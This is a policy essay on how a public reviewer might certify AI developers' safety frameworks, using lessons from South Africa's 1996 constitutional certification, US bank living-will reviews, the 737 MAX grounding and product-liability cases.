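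Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to meet the old insider requirement for Claude Opus 4 or delay the release. OpenAI could still have tightened its monitoring in August 2026. The reviewer would mainly need to know when training had begun. An officer could swear to that date, and the reviewer could check it against the company's computing records.

The rule would need to define training carefully, because developers often build a new model by training an existing one further. SB 53 already counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total computing power. If the rule treated a further-trained model as a continuation of the original, a company could not avoid the old requirement by renaming the model.

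It would also need an exception for requirements that prove impossible or harmful. A developer might discover, for instance, that a compulsory test gives attackers useful information, and ask the reviewer to let the change apply immediately. Because the developer would be asking for special treatment, the reviewer would be justified in confidentially inspecting the relevant drafts, advice and test results. The reviewer could then check that the problem was real and that the developer had not discovered it only when its model failed the test.

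For ordinary changes, the reviewer should need only the two texts, a public record of reasons and a sworn statement. The reviewer could inspect internal records if an employee contradicted the sworn statement or if the stated reason conflicted with the test results. Most staff could then still criticise a draft frankly without expecting an official to read every comment.

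## Refusal, resubmission and what a certificate settles

The Constitutional Assembly added the rules for a refusal only two weeks before it adopted its first text. The *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Third Amendment Act, 1996*, published in the Government Gazette on 24 April, required the Constitutional Court to return a non-compliant text with its reasons. The Assembly then had three months to pass an amended text that took those reasons into account, and one month after any further refusal. Continued failure could lead to a referendum or a new election, so members had good reason to repair the text quickly.

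### The nine findings

The Constitutional Court of South Africa refused certification on 6 September 1996 because of nine findings of non-compliance. It quoted them in full in its second judgment, *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996). The table shows each finding and how the Assembly fixed it.

| Part of the text | Why it failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Section 23, labour relations | Individual employers had no right to bargain collectively | Every employer has the right |
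| Section 241(1) | It shielded the Labour Relations Act from constitutional review | Deleted |
| Schedule 6, section 22(1)(b) | It shielded the law behind the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses | Deleted |
| Section 74, amendments | Most amendments needed no special procedure, and the Bill of Rights had no extra protection | Notice and waiting periods; six of the nine provinces must approve changes to the Bill of Rights |
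| Section 194 | A simple majority could remove the Auditor-General and the Public Protector, who investigates government misconduct | Removal needs a two-thirds majority |
| Section 196 | The Public Service Commission's powers were missing | A list of powers, with rules for appointing and removing members |
| Chapter 7, local government | It had no framework for municipal structures, no formal lawmaking procedure and unsuitable fiscal powers | Three categories of municipality and a procedure for passing by-laws |
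| Section 229 | It gave municipalities unsuitable taxing powers | New rules on which taxes they may impose |
| Provincial powers as a whole | They were substantially weaker than under the interim Constitution | Narrower grounds for national laws to prevail, and more provincial influence over the police |

*The Constitutional Court's second ruling*, a short account on the Constitutional Court of South Africa's website, counts eight defective provisions, perhaps because the finding on provincial powers did not concern one particular provision.

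Two of the defects needed only a deletion. In an ordinary case, judges can often strike out an unlawful clause and leave the rest of the law in force. But Section 71(2) required every provision to comply, so the Court had to send back the whole constitution even though it said the text met "the overwhelming majority" of the requirements.

The rule was sensible because the provisions depended on one another. For instance, the judges could not finish weighing the provinces' powers until they knew what the Public Service Commission would do. Even a deletion could upset a political bargain. Trengove, counsel for the Constitutional Assembly, pointed out that deleting section 241(1) would also remove a limited protection for employers' right to lock workers out. It was better for elected politicians to make that change than for judges to strike out the clause.

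The parts of a safety framework depend on each other in the same way. Suppose a company raises a threshold and promises a new safeguard to make up for it. If a reviewer refuses the safeguard, it should send back the threshold too, because certifying the threshold alone would let the company start using the looser rule without the protection that justified it.

### Repairing the text

In a first opinion, dated 9 September, Trengove suggested a fix for every defect. On 12 September the Assembly's Management Committee met to plan the redrafting. According to the Constitutional Assembly's *Announcements, Tablings and Committee Reports* (1996), the committee heard that the Court could not consider the text until February 1997 unless it received the new version by early October.

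The committee recalled the technical experts who had worked on the first text and asked them to draft the corrections. Two subcommittees of politicians were then to review the drafts, starting on 25 September and reporting by 7 October. Each had three seats for the ANC, two for the National Party and one for each of five smaller parties, including Inkatha. The ANC therefore had no majority on either, although it held well over half the seats in the Assembly.

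Trengove checked the repairs on 9 October, two days before the vote. His second opinion, the Constitutional Assembly's *Draft Amendments to New Text Opinion*, found that one of them had created a new problem. Section 23 now gave every employer the right to bargain collectively, but a new sentence let Parliament regulate collective bargaining. Trengove saw "a real risk" that this would allow unlimited regulation and so breach the principle the repair was meant to satisfy. The Assembly added a sentence requiring any such law to respect the Constitution's general limits on restricting rights.

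Trengove was less demanding about the new procedure for constitutional amendments. The draft required notice only of an amendment's "substance", left little time for comment and did not require anyone to take the comments into account. He called this "rather weak" but thought it would "probably pass muster". The version adopted on 11 October also required written comments to go before the National Assembly, though members could still ignore them.

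### The second review

The Constitutional Court of South Africa examined the amended text afresh. It invited written objections again, and objectors could raise new points or argue that the Court had been wrong to accept a provision the first time. Fewer people took part. The Democratic Party, Inkatha, the province of KwaZulu-Natal and 18 private objectors opposed certification, and the hearing lasted two and a half days instead of nine. The National Party told the Court it would not object.

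The judges conceded that they might have made mistakes in the first judgment, but they would keep to their earlier rulings unless someone showed that those rulings were clearly wrong. They warned that anyone attempting this had "a formidable task". Almost the same judges had considered the same provisions less than three months before, after hearing far more argument.

The Democratic Party found a weakness in the new protection for the Bill of Rights. Amending the Bill now required the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces, but Parliament could amend that requirement by an easier procedure. In theory, it could first weaken the requirement and then change the Bill. The judges examined each possible route and found that the National Assembly might be able to lower its own two-thirds threshold but could never remove the need for six provinces to agree.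 Stronger protection "may well have been desirable", they wrote, but the principles did not require it.

A safety framework could easily contain a worse version of this loophole. It might require board approval to weaken a safeguard but let the chief executive amend the section that contains that requirement. A reviewer should therefore check how the company can change its amendment rules.

Provincial powers again took up much of the judgment. The provinces' loss of power over tertiary education, local government and traditional leaders was the same as before. The judges could now also assess the Public Service Commission. Provinces could no longer create their own commissions, but together they would choose nine of the national commission's 14 members, so the Court called the loss small.

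The Assembly had partly offset these losses by making it harder for national laws to prevail over provincial ones and by giving the provinces more influence over the police. The national police commissioner would need a provincial government's agreement to appoint the province's police chief, with a minister mediating if they could not agree. The provincial legislature could also summon the chief to answer questions. The judges concluded that the provinces' powers were still weaker than under the interim Constitution, "but not substantially so", and certified the text on 4 December.

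The defect in section 23 is a good reason to review the whole of a resubmitted framework, not only the corrected passages, because a repair can cause a new breach. The Court's presumption in favour of its earlier rulings is also worth copying. Without it, a developer's rivals could easily delay the certificate by repeating every failed objection.

### Two provincial constitutions

Provinces could adopt their own constitutions, which the Court also had to certify. KwaZulu-Natal was the first to try. The Court heard the case in June 1996, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Constitution of the Province of Kwazulu-Natal 1996* (1996), and refused certification the same day it refused the national text. The Mail & Guardian's *Three wrongs make a right* (1996) reported that the judges called the document "fatally flawed" and said some provisions tried to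 "usurp the powers of the national government". The order contained so many negatives that BBC radio announced the opposite result. A reviewer of AI frameworks should state its decision in a sentence that nobody can misread, because investors may act on it within seconds.

The Western Cape had a much easier time. The Court refused its text on 2 September 1997, chiefly because the province had chosen an electoral system that the national Constitution did not allow. The Province of Western Cape's *Constitution of the Western Cape* (1997) records that the legislature passed an amended version on 11 September. The Court certified that version on 18 November in *Certification of Amended Text of Constitution of Western Cape, 1997* (1997).

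KwaZulu-Natal never obtained a certificate. Its drafters had claimed powers that no province possessed, and they could not correct this by editing a few clauses. A reviewer who refuses a framework should tell the developer whether it can fix the problem quickly, for example by adding a missing reporting duty, or needs to start again because its whole approach depends on an unacceptable level of risk.

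### A developer waiting for its certificate

The Court refused to certify the first text 119 days after receiving it. The Assembly passed an amended text 35 days later, and the Court certified it 54 days after that.

Frontier developers release new models in less time than the Court's first review took. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and by 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about eleven weeks after announcing that the original Astra had crossed its "critical" threshold.

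Most new models would not have to wait, however, because a developer could release them under its existing framework. The delay would matter when a company wanted to change its framework, which developers often do. Six weeks for a first review and two for a resubmission would probably be enough, because frameworks are short and the reviewer would not have to test a model. South African law set deadlines for the Assembly but none for the Court. A reviewer of commercial products needs a deadline, and the developer should have a right to go to court if the reviewer misses it. A missed deadline should not count as approval, because an overworked reviewer would then end up certifying the longest and most confusing frameworks.

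During the South African review, the interim Constitution kept Parliament, the courts and the tax system running. For a developer, the obvious equivalent is its last certified framework. A company that wanted looser rules would have to follow the stricter ones until the reviewer agreed, so any delay would be to its disadvantage. Companies could still do more than their old frameworks required without waiting for permission.

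Relying on a developer's earlier framework would not work in two cases. A new developer has none, and an established one may build a model with a dangerous capability that its old framework does not mention. The statute would need default rules for both cases. They could prohibit public release, restrict internal use to a small group and require strong protection against theft of the weights. Few companies would want to operate under these rules for long, which would encourage them to submit a good framework early.

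Refusal would also damage a company in a way it did not damage the Assembly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Delays S. African Constitution*, political leaders of all kinds welcomed the Court's ruling because it made the process more legitimate. A refused developer would be more likely to lose customers to a competitor. Some of that pressure is useful, but it would give companies a reason to fight every refusal and might lead a timid reviewer to accept a framework that should have been returned for revision.

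### Bank resolution plans

American bank regulators have rejected plans from some of the world's largest banks and required them to submit new ones. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires the biggest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review each plan. If they jointly find that a plan is not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, they tell the bank what is wrong and set a deadline for a new version.

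A bank that fails again can face higher capital requirements or limits on its growth. If it still has not corrected the plan two years later, the regulators can order it to sell parts of its business.

The first serious attempt at a refusal achieved little. In August 2014 the FDIC decided that the plans of 11 large banks were not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join the finding. Both agencies criticised the plans and asked for improvements, but they could not impose the statutory penalties without a joint finding.

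In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, and gave them until 1 October to correct specific deficiencies. Four did so. Wells Fargo corrected one of its three deficiencies, so in December the regulators barred it from setting up new international banking entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They also threatened to cap the size of some of its existing businesses if it did not correct the other two by the end of March. In April 2017 they announced that its revised plan had remedied the remaining deficiencies.

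This is encouraging evidence for referral back. All five banks repaired their plans within about a year, including one that failed at its first attempt and succeeded after the regulators limited its growth. The limits were a real penalty but did not threaten the bank's survival, so the regulators could credibly impose them. A reviewer that could only ban all of a developer's products might hesitate to do so. Lesser powers would let it first stop new releases, then restrict the company's largest training runs if the next framework also failed.

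The requirement for a joint finding is a weaker part of the design. In 2016 the FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs' plan and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, so neither bank had to meet the October deadline. If two agencies must agree to refuse a framework, a developer can avoid refusal by persuading only one of them.

The banks also stayed open throughout. Closing a large bank because of a bad plan could cause the panic the plan was meant to prevent, whereas a developer can usually postpone a new model without harming its existing customers. Bank regulation is therefore a good precedent for returning a document with reasons, but a much weaker one for making a company wait before it acts.

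It is also unclear how well the plans would work, because none of the American banks whose plans the regulators rejected has since gone bankrupt. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead of using the resolution plan they had prepared. They may have been right, but the episode shows that officials can approve an emergency plan and then prefer something else when the emergency comes.

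### Guidance and drafting merely to pass

The Court wrote its reasons in detail so that the Assembly could use them, and later observed that the drafters had treated the judgment as a "blueprint". This detail made the second round fast, but it also meant the drafters knew almost exactly how little they could change and still get a certificate.

Drafting a text to pass certification is harmless when the criterion describes what the public wants. Whether the Assembly deleted the clause protecting the Labour Relations Act out of conviction or because the judges had objected to it, courts could now review the Act. The danger is greater when the text only indicates how people will behave. A developer told that its safety council has too little power might let the council delay a launch by 24 hours, then schedule its meetings a week before each launch, so that any delay would run out before the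 launch date. The framework would be better on paper, but management would still decide everything.

The Constitutional Assembly went beyond the minimum in some places. It revised the table of emergency rights, although the Constitutional Court had not required this. It also strengthened the provinces' police powers, which its own counsel considered too minor to affect the result. The Court disagreed, saying that these powers had "played a material role" in its change of mind. So aiming for the bare minimum can be risky for the drafter too, at least when the reviewer has to make an overall judgement and nobody can predict how it will weigh each part.

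Unlike the Assembly's politicians, a developer's managers would not need the protections themselves, so they would have less reason to add any that nobody asked for. Keeping a reviewer's reasons vague might make it harder for companies to do only the minimum needed to pass, but it would also hurt honest companies, and a developer that could afford to hire former regulators would still guess the requirements better than a small one.

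The reviewer should explain the defect and the purpose of the criterion but leave the replacement wording to the company, much as the Court left the Assembly to choose its own amendment procedure. The reviewer should also ask the company to describe a realistic case in which the new wording would change a decision. For the safety council, the company would have to explain what would happen if the council found a serious problem on the morning of a launch, and the repair would not be enough if the same thing would have happened under the old wording.

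### What certification settled

Section 71(3) of the interim Constitution made the Court's decision to certify the text "final and binding", so no court could later reconsider whether the text complied with the principles. In their first judgment, the judges noted that they could not correct even an obvious mistake if they discovered it after certification. This was one of their reasons for checking every objection to the amended text, including those they had already dismissed.

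Certification was final because otherwise anyone who lost a case could argue that the Constitution was invalid, along with every law and court that depended on it. The parties that had given up power also needed to know that the settlement was finished.

The Court also tried to make its favourable readings of ambiguous provisions last. If a later court adopted a non-compliant reading, South Africa would have a constitution that should have failed certification, and it would be too late to refuse it. The judges therefore said that later courts should keep to the certified reading except in "the most compelling circumstances".

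Parliament could still amend the certified text through section 74, and the 34 principles no longer applied to its amendments. The new Constitution repealed the interim one, including the schedule that contained the principles, and did not require the Court to certify amendments against them. In *United Democratic Movement v President of the Republic of South Africa (No 2)* (2002), the Court upheld amendments that let municipal councillors change parties without losing their seats. It held that an amendment passed by the correct procedure becomes part of the Constitution, so nobody can challenge it for being inconsistent with the rest.

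The principles still have an indirect effect, because they required the Assembly to make amendment difficult. In December 2021 the ANC tried to change the property clause in the Bill of Rights so that the state could take land without compensation. The amendment won 204 votes to 145 in the National Assembly, but needed 267. By 2023 Parliament had passed eighteen amending Acts, none of which changed the Bill of Rights. A majority could abandon one of the principles, but only with help from other parties and, for many subjects, from the provinces.

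### Why a framework certificate should not be final

A company can amend its framework much more easily than South Africa's Parliament can amend the Constitution. It needs no votes from its opponents and may need only one meeting. If a certificate stayed valid after such changes, a developer could get approval for a strict framework in January and replace it in February. Every new version would therefore need certification before it took effect, unless the changes affected no one's duties.

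A developer should not decide alone which of its changes need review. In 1996 the Constitutional Assembly made many small edits that had nothing to do with the Court's findings. The first text allowed an Act to take effect on the day of publication or on "a later date", and the amended text removed the word "later". The Assembly's counsel noticed that Parliament could now pass laws that applied to the past. He concluded, probably correctly, that the principles did not forbid this, but hardly anyone reading quickly would have thought that the edit mattered. A developer could send the reviewer a marked copy of all its changes and adopt the ones it considers minor after ten days unless the reviewer objects.

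Certificates should also expire, even if the developer has changed nothing. A framework may fall behind because models have gained new abilities or because researchers have found a way around a common safeguard. A one-year term would fit yearly editions of the criteria. Renewal could be brief, since the developer would only have to address new criteria and new evidence. Bank regulators learned that a full review every year can be too much. They expected annual plans from the largest banks but moved in 2019 to a two-year cycle, in which full plans alternate with shorter ones. AI changes faster than banking, so a two-year interval would be too long, but a similar mix of full and partial reviews could work.

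A certificate for a framework's text would not show whether the company follows the framework, so the law should make the certificate depend on a regular audit of the company's conduct. The audit reports that Illinois will require from 2028 could go straight to the reviewer. A developer that had ignored its framework would then have to explain why before it could renew its certificate.

Some problems cannot wait for a renewal, so the reviewer also needs the power to withdraw a certificate if the developer gave it false information, repeatedly broke its own rules, or relied on a safeguard that has stopped working. Developers may spend billions of dollars training a model under rules the reviewer had approved, so they would reasonably object to losing the certificate. Except in an emergency, the reviewer should therefore give notice, hear the developer's answer and allow time for repairs. Withdrawal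 would normally stop new releases, and the reviewer would decide separately whether models already in use were dangerous enough to restrict.

Officials may be slow to admit that something they approved is unsafe. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX 8 in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The agency grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and many other authorities had already done so. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the design. A certification law could counter this reluctance by automatically suspending new releases after certain serious incidents until the reviewer had decided whether the framework was at fault.

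The power to withdraw a certificate would also make quick reviews safer. South Africa's judges had to be thorough because they could not correct a mistake later, whereas a reviewer of frameworks could decide in six weeks and act on new evidence afterward. But this works only if the reviewer is willing to use the power. Once millions of people depend on a model, withdrawing its developer's certificate will be much harder than refusing it at the start.

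### Liability

Developers would like a certificate to protect them from lawsuits, and they have a fair argument. If a public body has approved a company's safety rules and the company has followed them, it seems harsh for a jury to decide later that the rules were careless. Protection would also give companies a reason to seek certification where the law does not require it, the idea behind the first version of California's SB 813.

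In American law, federal approval of a product blocks some injury claims but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter had burst during a patient's heart procedure. The Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device barred state-law claims that its design and labelling were unsafe, because Congress had prohibited states from adding their own requirements. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The Court upheld her award even though federal regulators had approved the drug's warning label, because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning on its own.

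A safety framework is more like the drug label. The criteria set a minimum, and the developer can always do more. The developer usually learns about a new danger before the reviewer does, and complete immunity would remove one of its strongest reasons to respond before being forced to. Immunity would also prevent people injured because of a reviewer's mistake from recovering damages from the developer, although they had no part in the review. Where certification is compulsory, the state does not need to offer immunity to persuade companies to apply.

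Courts could still treat the certificate as evidence that the developer's written rules were reasonable when the reviewer approved them. The developer would have to show separately that it had followed those rules, and a victim could argue that later events should have led it to do more. Congress gave banks a narrower protection when it barred private lawsuits based on their resolution plans. A similar rule for frameworks would stop people from suing merely because a developer broke a promise in the document, but anyone injured by a model could still sue for negligence.

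If the reviewer has certified a framework based on a published reading of an unclear term, the attorney general should not be able to fine the company for acting on that reading. This protection would last until the reviewer gave notice of a change, and it would not apply if the company had obtained the certificate by hiding test results or other relevant facts.
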